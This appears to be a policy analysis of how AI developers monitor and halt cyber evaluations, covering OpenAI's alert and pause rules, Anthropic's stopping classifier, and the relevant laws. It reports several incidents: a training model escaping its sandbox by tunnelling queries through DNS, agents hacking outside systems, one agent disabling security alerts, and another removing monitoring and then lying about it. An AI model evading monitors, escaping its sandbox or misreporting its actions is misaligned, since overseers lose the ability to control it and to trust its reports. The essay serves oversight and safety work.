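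Cost is a modest objection to repeating the tests with blocking classifiers on. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, so the 12 runs that AISI completed cost roughly $2,000 in model use. A second set with the classifiers on would probably cost less, because many runs would end early. Staff time is likely to cost more than model use, especially for an outside evaluator that has to arrange access to the developer's full production system. A developer could save effort by running only a sample of its tasks both with and without the classifiers.

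Results are harder to interpret with a production prompt, which may make the exercise look more like ordinary work and so may make the model less likely to suspect a test. If the model's behaviour changes, the tester can't assume that the prompt's instructions are the whole reason. Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts suggest that testers could partly address this by varying the signs of realism separately from the safeguards.

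Testing a model both with and without its deployment safeguards is most useful when a developer relies on those safeguards to justify a release, or makes a public claim about how its product behaves. A developer that only wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can skip the test with safeguards.

Running each test with and without safeguards also can't make up for a poor choice of tasks. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the exercise's scope. Running all its existing exercises both ways would not have tested that situation. OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's worst behavior only after giving a limited number of staff access under monitoring. It then paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

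## What monitoring do developers and evaluators now require during tests?

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began requiring live monitoring of their cyber evaluations. OpenAI initially relied on a person to stop a run after an alert, while Anthropic built a classifier that stops runs automatically. Less than five weeks later, an OpenAI training run showed how slow relying on a person can be, and OpenAI has been automating its response since.

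### Which tests OpenAI monitors

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every evaluation that involves tools. The same rule applies to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. For Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use, such as when an employee asks the model to edit code.

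Exempting tests without tools makes sense, because a model without tools can only write text. The capability condition is harder to apply, because OpenAI often runs an evaluation to find out how capable a model is. A new research model could be stronger than expected and go through its first tests unmonitored. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the July attack as comparable in scale to Sol, so the rule would probably have covered it.

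OpenAI applies its strictest security standard to all cyber-related workloads, whichever model is being tested. A weaker model attempting a hacking test therefore runs in the strongest sandbox, even though the August rule doesn't require a monitor to read its reasoning.

By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads of models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. It is therefore unclear whether every Sol evaluation is monitored. The unmonitored workloads could be ordinary use, which the August rule does not cover for models at Sol's level.

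### From an alert to a pause

Suppose an agent in a cyber evaluation uses a stolen password to log in to a machine outside the test. A monitor may not read that step until the agent's turn ends. Once the monitor flags the activity, OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who can end the experiment immediately. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

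If both half-hours run their full length, the agent can keep acting for an hour after the monitor detects a problem. An hour's delay would have been short enough in July, when OpenAI's agents were online for days before they broke into Hugging Face, but far too long for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which began downloading people's data about 25 actions after finding the wrong company.

Slow responses to alerts are also a problem at night and on weekends, and the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. In August, OpenAI promised round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, but by October only alerts from frontier training could page a responder at night or on weekends. An alert from a cyber evaluation might wait until morning or until Monday, unless it was a type that pauses the work automatically.

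In June, the on-call staff traced an alert to a cyber evaluation and let the run continue. Under the new rule, responders should pause the run if they are unsure. But a responder who mistakes forbidden hacking for part of the exercise could still dismiss the alert, so responders need to be able to check the scope of the test when they review alerts.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol that defines which behaviours staff must escalate, who may stop a run and who must approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI restarted its tests in July before its leaders understood what the agents were doing. The company is developing tools that halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, since stopping one agent does little when hundreds are working together.

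### The training run of September 20

A real escape tested OpenAI's rule on Sunday. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's incident report, describes a model in training that had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. Its search tool didn't find enough, so it tried to reach Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly. These attempts failed because the training environment sent most web traffic to an offline store of saved pages.

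The model then found that the environment's DNS service returned real records for some web addresses. A DNS query can carry a short message in the address being looked up, and the model used such queries to send questions to an outside chatbot. It sent a question about the capital of France and received the answer "Paris". It then wrote a script and sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four were about ways to search the web, fetch pages or find services for tunnelling through DNS. It never identified the author, and it reported this at the end.

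The first outside answer arrived at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false, but the model kept running until 12:34.

OpenAI required a chain-of-thought monitor for this kind of training, so one was very probably running. It probably triggered the alert too, since NDTV Profit reports that the first check on frontier training runs is a model that reads the agent's reasoning and tool use. But Business Today credits OpenAI's monitoring system as a whole, so we can't be sure that the agent's reasoning led to the detection. A monitor that read only the tool calls might also have noticed a script that sent questions out through DNS.

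Detection therefore worked in this case, but the response overran its deadline by about two hours. This timeline fits the allegation in California's lawsuit. It would help to know whether staff hesitated or had no quick way to stop the run, because a better off switch would fix only the second problem. However, OpenAI's later review found earlier attempts of the same kind, some of which the company's systems should have detected but did not.

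### OpenAI's move towards automatic stopping

After the September escape, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. On September 29, it proposed that developers build *safety cases* for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

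Under the proposal, a live monitor with high recall would watch the agents. A priority alert would contact the person on call and automatically pause the affected run. The August rule didn't include an automatic pause, though one would have saved most of the time lost on September 20. Developers would also keep transcripts in write-once storage so nobody could alter them before an investigation. Automated graders wouldn't see a model's reasoning. Developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and further progress would be blocked if that rate crossed set thresholds.

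The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not cyber evaluations of finished models, so the August rule remains the relevant one for most of the tests discussed here. That is a little odd, since the breach that prompted much of this work began in an evaluation, and an automatic pause is easier to justify there than in training. A tester can usually repeat an attempt at a task, while a large training run may be expensive to interrupt.

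In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a system that cuts off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to write their own off switch. If someone had used it at 10:05 on September 20, the run would have ended before 10:06, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to stop a run.

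OpenAI also concluded that, given the current state of alignment and monitoring, it should train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the training environment, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a sensible precaution, but the July agents weren't meant to have internet access either, and a route through DNS is easy to overlook.

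### Anthropic's classifier and the case for stopping first

Anthropic chose automatic stopping from the beginning. Its classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unexpected internet access is the simplest trigger and perhaps the most useful, because detecting it doesn't require judging what the model believes. Anthropic's own incidents all involved unintended internet access.

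The classifier was one of several conditions for restarting Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations. The company also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and searched recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

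| Rule | First response to a serious violation | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Pages staff while the run continues | Pauses the run unless the alarm is shown to be false within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI, late October 2026 | Pauses the workload for some critical alerts and pages staff for others | Reviews the pause, or decides whether to order one |
| Anthropic's own evaluations | Blocks the action and ends the task | Investigates afterwards |
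| Anthropic's outside testers | Ends the exercise and flags it to a person | Investigates afterwards |

Automatic stopping suits evaluations unusually well because no customer is waiting for the result and the tester can repeat a run that the monitor ended by mistake. In the earlier example of 50,000 runs, if staff reviewed each alarm before stopping a run, they would need about 125 hours to check the roughly 500 false alarms, much of it while the runs were still in progress. With automatic stopping, they can check those runs the next morning and repeat any that need it. A human reviewer can, however, consider information the monitor lacks, such as a last-minute change to the test.

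Stopping a run can damage its score. When a run is long and expensive, a pause is a reasonable compromise because staff can resume the run if the alarm was false, although the practice target may have timed out by then. When an agent is about to send something to the live internet, I think the risk outweighs the damage to the score clearly enough that few testers would want to wait for a person to step in.

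### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Because its July incidents took place in a partner's environments, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It resumed outside cyber evaluations on this basis and follows the same practices itself.

By default, the sandbox has no internet access. It connects only to the interface through which the tester reaches the model, and the access keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, where the model can't steal them. Testers should verify this set-up before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.

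Before the real runs, the tester should have the model attack the sandbox. The model examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so a weakness that only one run in a thousand would find is still worth looking for.

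The tester should also confirm that each task is solvable. This is easy for an exercise with a planted weakness, since its designer can write a working attack. It is much harder for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where nobody may know which unsolved tasks are possible. Requiring this confirmation for every task would rule out some of the tests best able to reveal new abilities. For those tests, the tester could at least give the model a working way to abandon the task.

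Every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still makes sense, but the factual claim is false, and a model may take it as evidence that the internet it has found is simulated.

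Finally, a monitor given the scope should continuously check the model's thinking, actions and network activity. It can be another model or a set of fixed rules. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a way of checking that its partners do all this, so for now the practices depend largely on their cooperation.

### Who gets to read the reasoning

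An outside tester can monitor a model's reasoning only if the developer shares it. Ordinary customers usually get a summary at most, partly because the full reasoning could help competitors copy the model. A tester with customer-level access can still monitor commands and network traffic, but not the full reasoning that made such a difference in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

Developers have made exceptions for particular testers. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought before its release. According to Financial Express, AISI was able to report that Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before crossing them, and OpenAI included an AISI evaluation of Astra's monitorability in the model's system card. These arrangements show that giving testers access is feasible, but each is an agreement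 between one developer and one tester, and a tester who reads transcripts only after a run cannot use them to stop it.

The developer could instead run the monitor itself. The model's reasoning normally passes through the developer's servers, even when someone else owns the sandbox. The tester would supply the scope and the network records, and the developer would send back alerts or end the run. This protects the developer's secrets but makes the tester somewhat less independent, because the developer would learn what the tests contain and could see the results first. A government body testing for sensitive capabilities may not accept that. Giving the tester's monitor access to the reasoning under a confidentiality agreement avoids this problem.

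AISI has also shown how tests can rely less on monitoring. In its September tests of Astra, it simulated the responses to the model's tool calls, so the model had no access to a real network, computer or code repository. A missed alert couldn't have harmed anyone outside the test, though the simulation made the test somewhat less realistic.

Irregular, Google and Meta don't appear to have published comparable rules for live monitoring during tests, and neither does METR for the evaluations it runs itself. They may have changed their practices privately. Anthropic's request would also cover any of them that tests unreleased Anthropic models with reduced cyber safeguards.

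### Keeping the monitors working

Requiring a monitor is of little use if agents can switch the monitor off. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on October 3 an OpenAI employee asked a GPT-6.1 Sol agent to create evaluation tasks from staff feedback and told it not to send any messages about the work. The agent took this as a reason to disable the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent that was migrating a program removed the monitoring system and falsely told the user that it hadn't.

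Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" and is assessing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more widely. The first case looks like an overly literal reading of an instruction, but the false statement in the second is harder to excuse.

Both agents were doing ordinary coding work, with permission to change software. An agent inside a sealed evaluation shouldn't have that kind of access. But agents now help build evaluations, as the first agent was doing, so a mistake at that stage could leave later tests unmonitored. OpenAI is making its monitors harder for agents to disable. An evaluator could also trigger a test alert before each batch of runs to check that it reaches a person.

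Future models may also write down less of their reasoning for monitors to check. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. These are indirect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. This is a problem for OpenAI, which treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases.

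On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers that can't do this would have to improve their monitoring before building anything stronger. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations to decide when a model has reached the limit.

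Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges two problems with using perplexity as a shared measure: the figures are hard to compare between companies, and they miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### What the law requires

So far, companies have mostly set these monitoring rules themselves. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A cyber evaluation in a sealed sandbox seems to be exempt. A test with live internet access is less clearly exempt, though the Act's definition of real-world testing covers testing a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit a hacking exercise well.

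Despite the exemption, once a company puts one of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, the Act requires it to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, to reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require a monitor to read the model's reasoning during those evaluations. These duties may not apply at all to a research model that never reaches the market, like the one behind most of the July attack.

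California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

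OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, two months before the breach, in response to the Californian and European requirements. The framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the risk is that a model will circumvent oversight. It is unclear whether a model that exists only in a test environment counts as deployed internally.

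California's law doesn't require live monitoring during tests either, but it lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote its monitoring rule into that framework, the state could enforce it. The company can change a rule much more easily if it appears only in a blog post.
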